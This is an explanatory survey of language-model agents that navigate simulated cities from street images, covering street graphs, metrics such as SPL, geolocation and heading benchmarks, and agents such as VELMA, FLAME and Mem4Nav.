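# Language-model agents finding their way through simulated cities without GPS

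## The task: crossing a city by sight

Visual city navigation is the problem of reaching a destination in a city by looking at the streets, without GPS. In recent years, researchers have tested multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text, on this problem. They simulate part of a real city from street photographs, video or survey scans, place the model at a street corner and give it a destination. The model receives the view from that corner and picks a street, then receives the view from the next corner, and so on until it arrives or runs out of moves. Each attempt is called an episode, and a test often runs a hundred episodes per city.

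A multimodal model (MLLM) by itself only answers prompts. To make it travel, researchers add code that feeds it images, keeps notes from earlier steps and turns its answers into moves. The model together with its prompts, memory and code is called an agent. Researchers build these agents for different reasons. Watanabe, Miyai and colleagues (2026), in *360CityArena*, envision an assistant that could help someone who is lost or guide a blind pedestrian. Dalal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?*, want to know whether what a model has learned about real cities from the web is good enough to guide dozens of decisions in a row.

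### Streets as a graph

Many simulated cities are built from Google Street View, an archive of 360-degree street photographs called panoramas. Each panorama becomes a node in a street graph, and an edge joins two nodes if a person could move directly from one to the other. The AI company DeepMind built the StreetLearn environment this way. Each node in StreetLearn has a panorama, its latitude, longitude and altitude, the camera's orientation, the date of the picture and a list of neighbours (Mirowski, Banki-Horvath and colleagues, 2019, *The StreetLearn Environment and Dataset*). In *Touchdown*, Chen, Suhr and colleagues (2018) made a graph of part of New York with 29,641 panoramas and 61,319 edges, and labelled each edge with its heading, the compass direction in which it leaves the panorama. Their agent can go forward along the edge it faces, turn left or right to the next edge, or stop.

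Most nodes in such a graph offer no real choice of route. StreetLearn spaces its panoramas about 10 m apart, and its Wall Street region has 7,224 nodes and 7,496 edges. That is about 2.1 neighbours per node, so the agent can usually only go on or turn back. It chooses between streets at decision points, usually junctions, and some later designs include few other nodes. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive, Reflect, and Plan*, place a node every 50 m and attach one image for each street that leaves it. Dalal and colleagues show images only at intersections. Watanabe and colleagues use 602 clips of 360-degree video from 85 streets in Akihabara, a shopping district of Tokyo. Their graph has only 193 nodes and 305 edges, with an average of 3.16 branches per node, and the agent moves along the filmed street from one node to the next.

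Because of these differences, step counts are hard to compare between tests. A 2 km walk takes 200 moves at StreetLearn's spacing and 40 at the spacing Zeng and colleagues use. The routes Dalal and colleagues use are about 2 km long and contain an average of 44 decision points in New York and 80 in Tokyo, so an agent in Tokyo has nearly twice as many chances to go wrong over the same distance.

Street View's network also needs repair before anyone can test agents on it. Dalal and colleagues removed streets that led nowhere and added return links where one panorama linked to another but not back. They concede that some faults probably remain, such as panoramas with a misleading orientation. An agent may therefore occasionally fail because of an error in the graph.

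A graph also leaves out much of what walking involves. The agent cannot trip on a kerb, drift into traffic or stop halfway across a road. For that reason, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the report of a working group that drew up common rules for this research, recommended simulators with free movement. *UrbanGround* (2026) has since put agents into a continuous model of Hong Kong, but most experiments still use graphs.

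### Observe, remember, choose

At each turn, the simulator produces the images for the agent's current node. The agent's code puts them into a prompt along with the goal and whatever it has kept from earlier turns, and the model chooses an edge. The code carries out the move, and the cycle repeats until the agent arrives, declares itself finished or uses up its budget. Dalal and colleagues set the budget at 150 decision points.

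Agents without memory can get stuck. Zeng and colleagues describe one that walks into a dead end and keeps trying to go forward because the goal lies in that direction. In another case, the agent goes in circles because the direction of the goal changes as it moves. To fix this, they divide each turn into three parts. A vision model estimates the direction and distance of any landmark in view, a language model compares this estimate with earlier ones, and a planning step breaks the remaining route into pieces such as "go east until an intersection" and then picks a move. Dalal and colleagues keep images out of memory. At every decision, their model writes a short note that goes into the next prompt, along with a list of past moves and a record of earlier visits to the same corner.

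This arrangement is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. The state is the agent's true position and, in some designs, its heading. The simulator holds the state, while the agent gets only an observation, typically a few images that might match many corners in the city. The agent has to use its memory to narrow down which corner it is at.

Moves are deterministic, so an agent that chooses an edge always reaches the other end of it. All the uncertainty is therefore about where the agent is and where the goal lies. With a correct map, a known start and a known goal, the agent would only have to look up the shortest path. So when an agent fails on a sound graph, the cause lies in what it saw, remembered, knew or inferred. This makes failures easier to diagnose, but the task does not test how well an agent could steer a body along a pavement.

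### Counting arrivals

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal, but papers define "reaches" very differently. Chen and colleagues require the agent to stop at the goal panorama or one of its neighbours. In StreetLearn, the agent only has to come within 100 m of the goal, about one city block. Watanabe and colleagues allow 10 m in most of their tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 m as the typical threshold in the wider field of agents that navigate from images and language. Because a park or a large building covers more than one node, Dalal and colleagues draw a polygon around each destination and count the agent as arrived when it reaches the boundary.

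Who ends the episode also matters. Anderson and colleagues wanted the agent to announce that it had finished, so that it would not get credit for stumbling on the goal. Some researchers also report an oracle success rate, which counts every episode whose path touched the goal area at any moment. (An oracle is a test condition that replaces one component with the true answer, in this case the agent's decision to stop.) The polygon rule of Dalal and colleagues has much the same effect, since an agent that enters the right park succeeds even if it doesn't recognise the park.

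Success rate ignores detours. For this Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL, which has become the standard companion measure. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$\frac{r}{\max(w, r)}$$

where $r$ is the length of the shortest route and $w$ is the distance the agent actually walked. SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes. Suppose the shortest route is 1.8 km and the agent arrives after 2.5 km. The episode scores 1.8/2.5 = 0.72. If it walks 2.5 km and does not arrive, it scores 0. Over these two episodes the success rate is 50% and SPL is 0.36.

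Average SPL can never exceed the success rate. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores at most 1 because the denominator is at least as large as $r$. The average is therefore no higher than the fraction of episodes that succeed, and the two are equal only if every successful episode followed a shortest route. This bound can expose errors in published figures. Dalal and colleagues report that the model o3, without their added method, reaches its goal in 48% of New York episodes with an SPL of 0.490, which is impossible. SPL exceeds the success rate in seven of the 24 pairs of figures for models without the method, so at least one number in each of those seven pairs must be wrong.

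SPL has weaknesses even when it is calculated correctly. A score of 0.5 can mean that half the episodes succeeded by the shortest route, or that all of them succeeded by routes twice as long as necessary. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that SPL varies a good deal from sample to sample, because each episode either succeeds or fails, and that it does not penalize turning on the spot. The paper also warns against comparing SPL across datasets whose routes differ in length. A detour of 200 m cuts the score to 0.6 on a route of 300 m but only to 0.91 on a route of 2 km.

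### What "without GPS" leaves in

Anderson and colleagues asked researchers to state plainly whether an agent has GPS or a perfect record of its own movement. The movement record is easy to overlook. Agents "without GPS" work under at least four conditions, listed here from the most help with position to the least.

1. A position marker on a map. The agent sees a map with a dot for its location and, usually, a sign of which way it faces. This is the simulated equivalent of GPS. Watanabe and colleagues run their agents both with and without it.
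2. Exact dead reckoning. Dead reckoning means keeping track of position by adding up one's own moves from a known start. A walker's tally drifts, but a simulator's does not. In a sample prompt from Zeng and colleagues, the agent reads that it is at (22, 17), that the node to the north is at (22, 18) and already visited, and that the node to the south is at (22, 16) and still new.
3. Recognised nodes and compass-named moves. The agent gets no coordinates. Its code does notice when it returns to a corner, how often it has been there and which way it left, and its moves have names such as "west". Dalal and colleagues work under this condition.
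4. The current images alone. Any further idea of position must come from the agent's own reading of the pictures and its own memory of them. DeepMind's StreetLearn agents belong here.

Conditions 2 and 3 help the agent more than they seem to. If the agent knows its exact coordinates, one accurate estimate of the goal's direction and distance is in principle enough to work out the goal's coordinates too. After that, it needs only arithmetic and a way round the obstacles. Recognising a node by sight is hard because a corner looks different when one enters it from another street, but the code does this for the agent by matching an identifier. Compass names solve only part of self-localisation, since they give the agent's heading but not its place in the city.

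Every experiment in the following sections falls somewhere on this scale, but the scale does not measure overall difficulty. Prior exposure to the streets, as in StreetLearn, or a model's general knowledge of a famous city can make up for a lack of position information.

### What landmarks do for people

A landmark is a recognisable thing with a known place that helps someone work out their position or direction. Much of the vocabulary comes from urban planning. In *The Image of the City* (1960), Kevin Lynch used interviews and field studies in Boston, Jersey City and Los Angeles to find out how people picture the places they move through. He sorted the contents of those pictures into paths, edges, districts, nodes and landmarks. Two of these words have different meanings in graph theory. Lynch's edge is a boundary, such as a shore or a railway cutting, and his node is a strategic spot that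 people can enter, such as a square or a station. However, he called the street intersection "the point of decision", which is close to what agent researchers mean by a node.

According to Lynch, a landmark's key feature is singularity, meaning that it stands out against its background. For example, a small grey wooden building among the large blocks of Seventh Street in Los Angeles caught the attention of a surprising number of people. Position also helps, especially at a junction where people must choose a path. The Telephone Building at Bowdoin Square in Boston helped people stay on Cambridge Street.

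Lynch separated distant landmarks from local ones. A tower on the skyline is visible from many places, but in Boston mainly newcomers used such towers to choose routes, and the towers gave them little more than a general direction. Few people knew exactly where the towers stood or how to reach their bases. People relied far more on local landmarks, such as shop fronts, signs and trees visible only from nearby. They used these in sequence. One detail led them to expect the next, some triggered a turn, and others reassured them afterwards that the turn had been right. The sequence could fail when someone met the landmarks in reverse or out of order, and a single isolated sign was easy to miss.

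The interviews covered a small number of residents (Lynch mentions thirty in connection with one Boston square), and the book is about people who mostly knew their city. It is still a useful guide to what to expect from a test. A goal described as "300 metres northeast of the skyscraper" requires a distant landmark and gives a bearing, which may lead into a dead end. Written directions past a playground and a red ladder require local landmarks in the right order. Lynch also found that most people missed a gentle curve in Massachusetts Avenue, assumed the street was straight, and so got their whole map of Boston wrong. Moves named by compass direction would prevent this heading error.

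### Before language models: StreetLearn

The best-known earlier attempt used no language model. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained neural networks at DeepMind by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent played courier in Street View graphs of New York, London and Paris. It saw a cropped image of 84 by 84 pixels, could turn or move forward, and earned a reward each time it came within 100 m of a goal, whereupon it got a new one. It learned to cover distances of kilometres, but only in streets it had trained on. When the researchers withheld some areas as destinations during a billion steps of training, the agent later missed 11% of goals in withheld squares about 250 m wide and 38% in squares about 1 km wide. A new city required further training. (The agent's name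 was CityNav, which Dalal and colleagues later gave to their unrelated benchmark.)

Mirowski and colleagues describe each goal by its distance from landmarks, which are 644 map coordinates they chose by hand across the three cities. The agent receives a list of numbers, one per landmark, that express how close the goal is to each. For a goal at distance $d_i$ from landmark $i$, the number is $e^{-\alpha d_i}/\sum_k e^{-\alpha d_k}$ with $\alpha = 0.002$, so nearby landmarks get the largest values and remote ones get values close to zero. The researchers did not show the agent what stood at these points, and it never had to recognize a landmark in an image. They left learning landmarks from images to future work. Cutting the list to an eighth of its length did little harm to performance, and plain latitude and longitude worked best in the researchers' comparison.

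Agents built on language models have since replaced reinforcement learning in most tests, and it now appears mainly as a baseline. They are attractive because a multimodal model can take its goal in ordinary words and can recognize some of a city's towers and interpret some of its street signs without training on any routes there.

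## Telling where a single street view is and which way it faces

An agent without GPS has to work out where it is and which way it faces before it takes its first step. Researchers have tested both abilities with single images. Most tests of position come from research on photo geolocation, in which a model estimates the latitude and longitude where a photograph was taken. Much of this research is about privacy, because a model that does this well could help a stalker find someone from a holiday picture.

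### Country, city, street

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photographs and found that the results depended heavily on the kind of photograph. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of images resembling social-media posts within 1 km of their true location. On 500 random street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 km, the best score of the 25 models. About 85% of the social-media-like images contain text, while the street views include rural areas. Averaged over the four sets, o3 was best at naming places, with the right country for 77.5% of images and the right city for 41.3%. A smaller model, o4-mini, gave no usable coordinates for 61% of images, mostly because it refused to answer, so its distance scores probably understate its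 ability.

More recent tests focus on city streets. *ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,207 panoramas from large cities and showed each model a single 90-degree view. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 2,524 street images hand-picked for clear clues. The table gives the percentage of images that each model placed within a given distance of the true location.

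| Test | Model | 500 m | 1 km | 2 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | GPT-4o | – | 5.0 | – | 63.9 | 68.9 | 85.4 |
| Xue and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | – | 15.0 | – | 74.0 | 81.7 | 93.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 5.3 | – | 13.2 | 39.4 | 47.3 | 67.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 | – | 17.0 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.9 | – | 23.3 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 78.8 |

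In every row, accuracy falls most steeply between 25 km and 1 or 2 km. The models often identify the right city but rarely the right place within it. When Xue and colleagues asked for the name of the street, Gemini 3 Flash got it right for 5.4% of the images.

Median errors can hide this. Gemini 3 Flash's median error in the same test was 7.3 km, but all the panoramas came from within about 5 km of a city centre. A model that recognised the city and answered with the coordinates of its centre would do better. The 15% within 1 km is somewhat better evidence of local knowledge, although the researchers favoured roads near the centre, so a guess at the centre would sometimes fall within 1 km too.

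The median also doesn't reflect how far off the worst guesses are. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), a study of how to protect photographs from geolocation, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 km and a mean error of 521 km. About 5% of its guesses were more than 2,500 km off.

Looking around helps models locate a street view. When Xue and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash turn, tilt and zoom the camera, the share of its guesses within 1 km rose from 15% to 23%. Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAgent*, also let models move through Street View for up to eight actions before answering. Gemini 3 Flash named the right city in 39.5% of cases from four fixed views and in 50.1% when it could move. Six volunteers, mostly casual players of the geography game GeoGuessr, named the right city in 7.1% of cases. Moving mainly refined guesses that were already reasonable. The median error of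 the first guess was 847 km in rounds that ended with the right city and 2,341 km in rounds that ended with the wrong one. An agent that starts out confident but wrong about its position may therefore stick to its first guess even as evidence against it accumulates.

### What the models go by

Xue and colleagues prompt the model to look for five kinds of clue: architecture, signs, vegetation, terrain and infrastructure. Infrastructure includes the side of the road people drive on, the colour of number plates and the shape of electricity poles. These mostly identify a country. A shop name or a telephone code can narrow the search much further.

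In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined which features went with correct answers. Models were more likely to name the right city when they reported an urban scene, a street-level view or a distinctive landmark. The most frequent words in o3's written reasoning included "sign", "street", "road" and "lane". Colours were also common, perhaps because road markings differ between countries (yellow centre lines suggest the United States, for example). The image descriptions used in this analysis came from the models themselves, and some were unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.67% of images, compared with about 42% for the others, so its landmark reports predicted almost nothing.

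A model can also read a clue correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models often correctly noted tropical vegetation and motorcycle traffic in street views of South-East Asia but then chose the wrong country. The models mistook Thai locations for Vietnamese ones 23% of the time.

One remedy is to have the model look clues up. Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash propose up to three places, then check them by reading text in the image, searching the web and consulting map data. In one case the model recognised a wholesale market but put it in Mexico City. The businesses near that address didn't match the photograph, while those near a market in Guadalajara did, so the system corrected its answer. Across all images, the share placed within 500 m of their true location rose only from 14.9% to 16.9%. Web search contributed the most to this gain. Without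 it the share was 11.9%, lower than for the model on its own.

### Why 300 metres is too far

An error of 300 m is excellent for photo geolocation, because it narrows the Earth's land surface from about 150 million square kilometres to a circle of less than 0.3 square kilometres. But it is nearly useless for an agent at a junction. On a square grid with junctions 100 m apart, a circle of radius 300 m around one junction contains 29 of them. The agent cannot tell which one it is at, so it cannot use a map to find out where each street leads.

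The harm depends on how far away the goal is. If the agent's estimate of its position is wrong by $e$ and the goal is at distance $d$, the direction it computes towards the goal can be wrong by up to

$$\arcsin\left(\frac{e}{d}\right) \quad \text{for } e < d.$$

A position error of 300 m can throw off the computed direction to the goal by up to about 9° when the goal is 2 km away and 37° when it is 500 m away. Once the goal is within 300 m, the computed direction can even point directly away from it. A rough position is therefore good enough for setting off, but not for the last few turns or for recognising arrival under a rule as strict as the 10 m that Watanabe and colleagues use.

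In navigation tasks the city is usually known, so models' high scores for identifying the country and city are of little use. Agents need short-range accuracy, which is where models are weakest. But an agent that can estimate its position even roughly by dead reckoning only has to tell a handful of nearby corners apart, which should be much easier than placing a photograph from anywhere in the world.

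### Matching a view to a map

Being good at placing photographs does not seem to make a model good at directions. Xue and colleagues also asked questions about spatial layout, such as where an object would be after a 90-degree turn to the right. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest 1 km accuracy of the nine models in their main comparison and the lowest average on the spatial questions, 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was second-best on the former and second-worst on the latter. On questions that involved an imagined turn, no model in the main comparison exceeded 21%. The researchers themselves report a strong correlation between geolocation and the other abilities, but the scores of their two best geolocators point the other way. (GPT-5, which they tested separately, averaged 64.9% on the spatial questions.)

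*m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) tests heading alone. The model gets an overhead map of a junction, with north at the top, and a Street View image taken within 5 m of the junction's centre. Lettered arrows on the map mark the streets leaving the junction, and the model has to pick the arrow that shows which way the camera was facing. Because the position is given, recognising the city doesn't help. The test has 20,000 questions from 32 cities. Each question has two to seven arrows, with a median of three, and random guessing would score 31.4%.

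| Who answered | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Expert (one of the dataset's authors) | 95.0 |
| Eight human annotators, average | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.5 |

The gap between people and the best model is smaller than it may look. Ten annotators answered all 200 questions set aside for people, but Shin and colleagues left two of them, who scored 42% and 22%, out of the average because their answers disagreed with everyone else's. With them included, the human average would be 64.0%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. The exclusion is defensible, since the annotator who scored 22% had misunderstood what the map marker stood for and so reversed nearly every heading. Still, ordinary people find the task hard, and only the expert came close to a perfect score.

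Gemini 3 Pro trailed people mainly at difficult junctions. On the third of questions that people answered fastest, it scored 82% and people scored 83%. On the third that people answered slowest, it scored 50% and people scored 63%. The models also did worse at symmetrical junctions. Among junctions with three arrows, Gemini 3 Pro got 59% right when the arrows were almost evenly spaced, as in a Y, and 73% when the layout was less regular, typically a straight road with a side street.

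If an agent had to work out its heading afresh at every corner with 65.2% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get ten corners in a row right only 1.4% of the time. With the expert's 95% accuracy, it would do so 60% of the time. This is a worst case, because an agent that knows its heading at one corner can usually work out its heading at the next by remembering its turns.

### Left, right, east and west

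The first error Shin and colleagues describe is confusing two ways of giving directions. "Left" and "right" are relative to the viewer and change when the viewer turns, while "east" and "west" are relative to the map and stay fixed.

Suppose an agent faces south and sees a shop on its left. Compass directions run clockwise from north at 0°, so south is 180°, and left means 90° anticlockwise from wherever the agent faces. The shop therefore lies at 180° − 90° = 90°, which is east. In general,

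$$\text{map direction} = \text{heading} + \text{angle in view} \pmod{360°},$$

where the angle in view is −90° for left, 0° for straight ahead and +90° for right. For the four main headings this gives:

| Facing | Left is | Right is |
|---|---|---|
| North | West | East |
| East | North | South |
| South | East | West |
| West | South | North |

On a map with north at the top, west is on the left. A reader who treats the map's left as the viewer's left will be correct when the viewer faces north, but will swap left and right when the viewer faces south. This left-right inversion can lead an agent to choose the wrong street. If an agent faces south and its goal lies to the east, it should turn left, but with the inversion it turns right and walks away from the goal.

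In *m2sv* the model has to find the heading, so it must run the conversion in reverse or try it for each arrow. In one question that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved, the photograph showed a park on the left and a tall building on the right. The map had a baseball field to the north-west of the junction, a long building to the north-east and a large building to the south-west. If the camera faced west, the field would be on the right, which contradicts the photograph. If it faced north, the field would be on the left and the long building on the right, so north is the answer. In a question that a model got wrong, the correct street curved left in both the photograph and the map, but the model described the curve on the map as a right-hand one and so rejected the street.

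Shin and colleagues list several other failures. Models ruled out streets because of roof colours, which depend on the light and are hard to judge from the ground. One model placed a swimming pool at the corner house when it was two houses away, another reported an underpass that did not exist, and another treated two directions along the same road as roads of different widths. Some traces matched left and right correctly and then contradicted themselves a sentence later. Shin and colleagues give examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from inversion.

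In the tests by Dalal and colleagues, moves are named by compass direction, so the agent has less to work out about where it is and which way it faces. Watanabe and colleagues' grid localisation test and the orientation questions in *UrbanGround* cover related skills in environments built for navigation.

### What training adds

Shin and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. They first trained it on worked solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro that reached the right answer, and then used reinforcement learning. Accuracy on 10,000 questions rose from 34.3% to 39.8% after the first stage and to 43.9% after the second. Little of this gain carried over to other tasks. On MindCube, another test of spatial reasoning, the trained model scored 41.0% against the original's 24.6% in one format when both had to answer immediately, but 46.1% against 46.9% when both could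 reason first. Training may have taught the model how to approach this kind of question more than how to relate a view to a map.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small effect with *CVSBench*, a benchmark that includes questions in which a model picks the arrow on a satellite image that matches a street photograph. Training models to reason in words about the scene improved results by about 1.75% on average across the question types in that part of the benchmark. Giving models an artificially generated overhead view instead improved them by 3.34%, which suggests that words may be a poor medium for this kind of reasoning.

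Training can work very well in a much simpler setting. *Where Am I?* (Borate, Shah and Vadali, 2026) simulated a small indoor arena for a robot, with 36 floor cells about 0.57 m wide and eight to ten objects such as shoes, cones and toolboxes. The model had to give the robot's cell and heading from a camera image, a laser scan of distances and a grid map that named the object in each occupied cell. Without training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B found the right cell in 4% of cases, barely above the 2.8% expected by chance. After fine-tuning on about 120,000 examples it reached 98.23%, and a version without the laser still reached 95% when at least one object was in view. The fine-tuned model scored 91% with types of object that were not in its training data, and 73% when half the objects were missing from the map.

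Borate and colleagues then used an image generator to change the arena's lighting, textures and colours without changing its layout. Accuracy in identifying the cell fell to 25%, or four of only 16 images, though the average error was 0.42 m, less than the width of a cell. Heading accuracy held up better, at 87.5%. The model could evidently still estimate its position roughly, but without the precision that had made its score so high. An error of that size would hardly matter on a street, but the arena is too small and tidy to show how large the error would be in a city where the light, shop fronts and trees keep changing.

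## Following written directions past landmarks

An agent with written directions has much less need to work out where it is, which models find very hard, because someone has already planned the route. The agent only has to carry out instructions such as turning right at the end of the block, passing a park on the left and stopping at a grey door. Researchers call this task vision-and-language navigation. *VELMA* (Schumann, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first agent to use a large language model for this task in Street View. Later agents do considerably better, but VELMA's design is easy to follow step by step, and researchers still use it for comparison.

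### What the directions give away

VELMA's two datasets share the Manhattan street graph from *Touchdown*. The Touchdown dataset has 9,326 routes. Its annotators followed each route in Street View and wrote directions as they went, so the directions often mention visual details such as the colour of a shop. The other dataset, map2seq, has 7,672 routes. Its annotators saw only a map and referred to the shops, parks and churches marked on it. Other annotators then checked the directions by following them in Street View. Routes in both datasets are usually 35 to 45 nodes long.

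Touchdown is harder than map2seq because the agent starts out facing a random direction and must first turn until the view matches the text, for example until some scaffolding is on its right. In map2seq, the agent starts out facing the right way. Map2seq routes are also always shortest paths, which leaves fewer sensible choices at each junction, while Touchdown routes can loop back almost to the start.

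In both datasets, the directions specify the route, the order of the landmarks and the place to stop. An agent at a four-way junction has three ways to continue without turning back, so four such junctions in a row allow 81 routes, and the directions single out one of them. They also tell the agent which landmark to expect next, much like the sequences of local landmarks that Lynch's interviewees relied on. Neither dataset uses street names or compass directions, only left and right as the walker sees them, so the agent doesn't have to match its view to a map. It can succeed without knowing where in Manhattan it is, as long as it knows which sentence of the directions it has reached. After a wrong turn, however, the directions no longer describe what the agent sees, and they rarely explain how to get back.

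### One step of VELMA

VELMA's language model never receives an image. Other components turn the street into sentences, and the model reads those.

Before the agent sets off, GPT-3 lists the landmarks in the directions, an average of 2.7 per route. Schumann and colleagues checked 50 lists from each dataset by hand and found hardly any errors.

At each node, the code cuts five views out of the panorama: straight ahead, and 45° and 90° to either side. An image-text model called CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a caption, compares each view with a caption such as "picture of a blue bench". Some captions get high scores on almost any street, so the raw score is not enough. The researchers therefore also scored each caption against views from about 20,000 panoramas in the training area, and used the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those scores to standardise the new one:

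$$z = \frac{\text{CLIP score} - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The agent counts a landmark as visible if $z$ is above 3.5. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one view in 4,300 would pass. The researchers chose this threshold by looking at a handful of examples. At a threshold of 3.0, a view accepted as "Bank of America" showed an HSBC branch, and one accepted as "yellow truck" showed a white truck. At 4.0, the accepted views for both landmarks were correct.

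A template then turns the result into a sentence, such as "There is a blue bench on your left." If three or more edges leave the node, it adds a sentence that gives the type of junction. The code appends these sentences to the prompt, which already holds the directions and all earlier observations and moves. The language model then picks the most likely next word from five options: forward, left, right, turn around and stop. The simulator carries out the move and the next step begins.

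In the researchers' example, the directions begin with a blue bench that should be on the right. In the first observation the bench is on the left, so the model turns around. It walks forward until a three-way junction appears in the prompt, where it turns right as instructed. It then passes a park on its left, turns right again at a four-way junction, passes a black fire hydrant and stops when the grey door appears in the prompt.

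The code generates the junction reports by counting edges in the graph. Schumann and colleagues justify this by pointing out that Street View shows its human users arrows for the available directions. The reports still help the agent considerably, because on a real pavement it would have to recognise junctions by sight.

### Results in new and familiar streets

Schumann and colleagues tested VELMA in unseen areas, with test routes in a different part of lower Manhattan from the training routes. Schumann and Riezler (2022) introduced this split in *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* because earlier researchers had tested agents on the same streets used for training. They also built ORAR, the strongest agent before VELMA. ORAR is a small neural network without a language model that learns from the directions and from image features. The table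 gives success rates under Touchdown's arrival rule (the goal node or a neighbour) on the development sets, which researchers use to check an agent before the final test.

| Agent | Learned from | Touchdown (%) | map2seq (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELMA with GPT-3 | two examples in the prompt | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| VELMA with GPT-4 | two examples in the prompt | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| ORAR | full training set | 22.6 | 29.9 |
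| VELMA with LLaMA-7B | full training set | 23.4 | 41.3 |
| VELMA with LLaMA-7B | full training set and its own attempts | 26.0 | 45.3 |

GPT-4 did surprisingly well on map2seq for a model given only two examples and no images. Most other models failed with the same prompt. LLaMA-2 made the right choice at 48% of key points (the start, each junction and the goal) on Touchdown and 58% on map2seq. However, it completed only 2.1% and 3.2% of routes, respectively, because one wrong choice usually makes the agent fail the whole route.

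The last row of the table shows the effect of changing how the model was trained. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the correct route move by move, so it never has to recover from a mistake. For half the training examples, the researchers instead let the model walk by itself. If it stopped at the goal, they treated its own moves as correct. If not, they trained it on the shortest path to the goal from wherever it had strayed. The agent learned to walk past an uncertain stopping place and turn back once it saw the landmark that meant it had gone too far.

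On the final test in unseen areas, this version reached 26.4% on Touchdown and 47.5% on map2seq. *FLAME* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for VELMA in familiar streets, at 27.4% and 48.7%. ORAR depended much more on familiar streets. In Schumann and Riezler's tests, its success rate fell from 29.1% in seen areas to 14.9% in unseen ones on Touchdown, and from 46.7% to 30.3% on map2seq.

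Part of ORAR's drop came from a fault in the simulator. After each forward move, the original Touchdown environment turned the agent towards the nearest outgoing street. Suppose the agent reaches a junction heading 20°, where the street ahead leaves at 345° and the street on the right at 50°. The simulator turns the agent towards the right-hand street because it is nearer (30° away against 35°), and if the agent then follows an instruction to turn right, it will turn too far. Schumann and colleagues corrected this for VELMA, and when they retrained ORAR in the corrected environment it reached 19.1% and 32.5% in unseen areas, still far below its results in seen areas. VELMA's sentences probably carry over better because "There is a park on your left" reads the same in every district, while image features also reflect what particular streets look like.

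### FLAME and Mem4Nav

Xu and colleagues gave the street images directly to a multimodal model instead of first converting them to sentences. They fine-tuned their agent, FLAME, first to describe single street views, then to summarise short routes, and finally to follow the directions in Touchdown and map2seq. Training took 14 hours on one graphics processor. FLAME reached 40.2% on Touchdown and 52.4% on map2seq, both on the original test sets, which use streets that also appear in the training data. The first two phases added only about one point on Touchdown and three on map2seq, so most of the improvement over earlier agents came from the model itself and from ordinary training on routes.

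FLAME did best when it looked directly at only the most recent view. Letting it look back over more earlier images generally lowered its success rate, perhaps because most of them were irrelevant to the next move. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mem4Nav*, tried a memory that retrieves only what seems relevant. It has four parts:

- An octree, which divides space into nested cubes and files each observation under the cube where the agent made it.
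- A graph of landmarks and junctions, with links between those the agent has travelled between.
- A long-term memory attached to both structures. It compresses observations with a reversible function, so the agent can recover the original instead of a blurred summary.
- A short-term memory of up to 128 recent observations, which discards those that are old and rarely used.

At each step the agent first searches the short-term memory for similar observations from nearby. If it finds no good match, it searches the long-term memory for the most similar records. FLAME receives the retrieved records as extra input alongside the image. For VELMA, the code writes them into the prompt as short notes on what the agent saw and at which coordinates.

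He and colleagues added this memory to VELMA, to FLAME and to a modular agent of their own, which uses separate components for perception, planning and choosing moves. All the results in the table are for familiar streets.

| Agent | Touchdown, without → with Mem4Nav (%) | map2seq, without → with Mem4Nav (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Modular agent | 29.3 → 42.2 | 50.5 → 57.6 |
| VELMA | 27.4 → 34.0 | 48.7 → 56.8 |
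| FLAME | 40.2 → 48.5 | 52.4 → 60.4 |

The gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from better recall. Mem4Nav stores everything by the agent's coordinates, which the original VELMA and FLAME never received. These coordinates move the agents from the hardest of the four conditions in the first section towards exact dead reckoning. The scores for VELMA and FLAME without Mem4Nav also match those that Xu and colleagues had published to the second decimal place. If He and colleagues copied these scores instead of retraining the agents, differences in training may explain part of the gain. He and colleagues also define success as stopping within 3 m of the goal, while the older scores allow stopping at a neighbouring node, which is usually farther away.

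Removing components one at a time doesn't fully show where the gains come from. The full memory added 8.3 points to FLAME's score on the Touchdown test set, but removing the landmark graph lowered the score by only 2.7 points, and removing any other component lowered it by less than one. Either the components largely duplicate each other or something else contributes to the gain. For the modular agent, taking out the long-term memory removed 10.7 of the 12.9 points gained, so the stored observations seem to matter at least for that agent.

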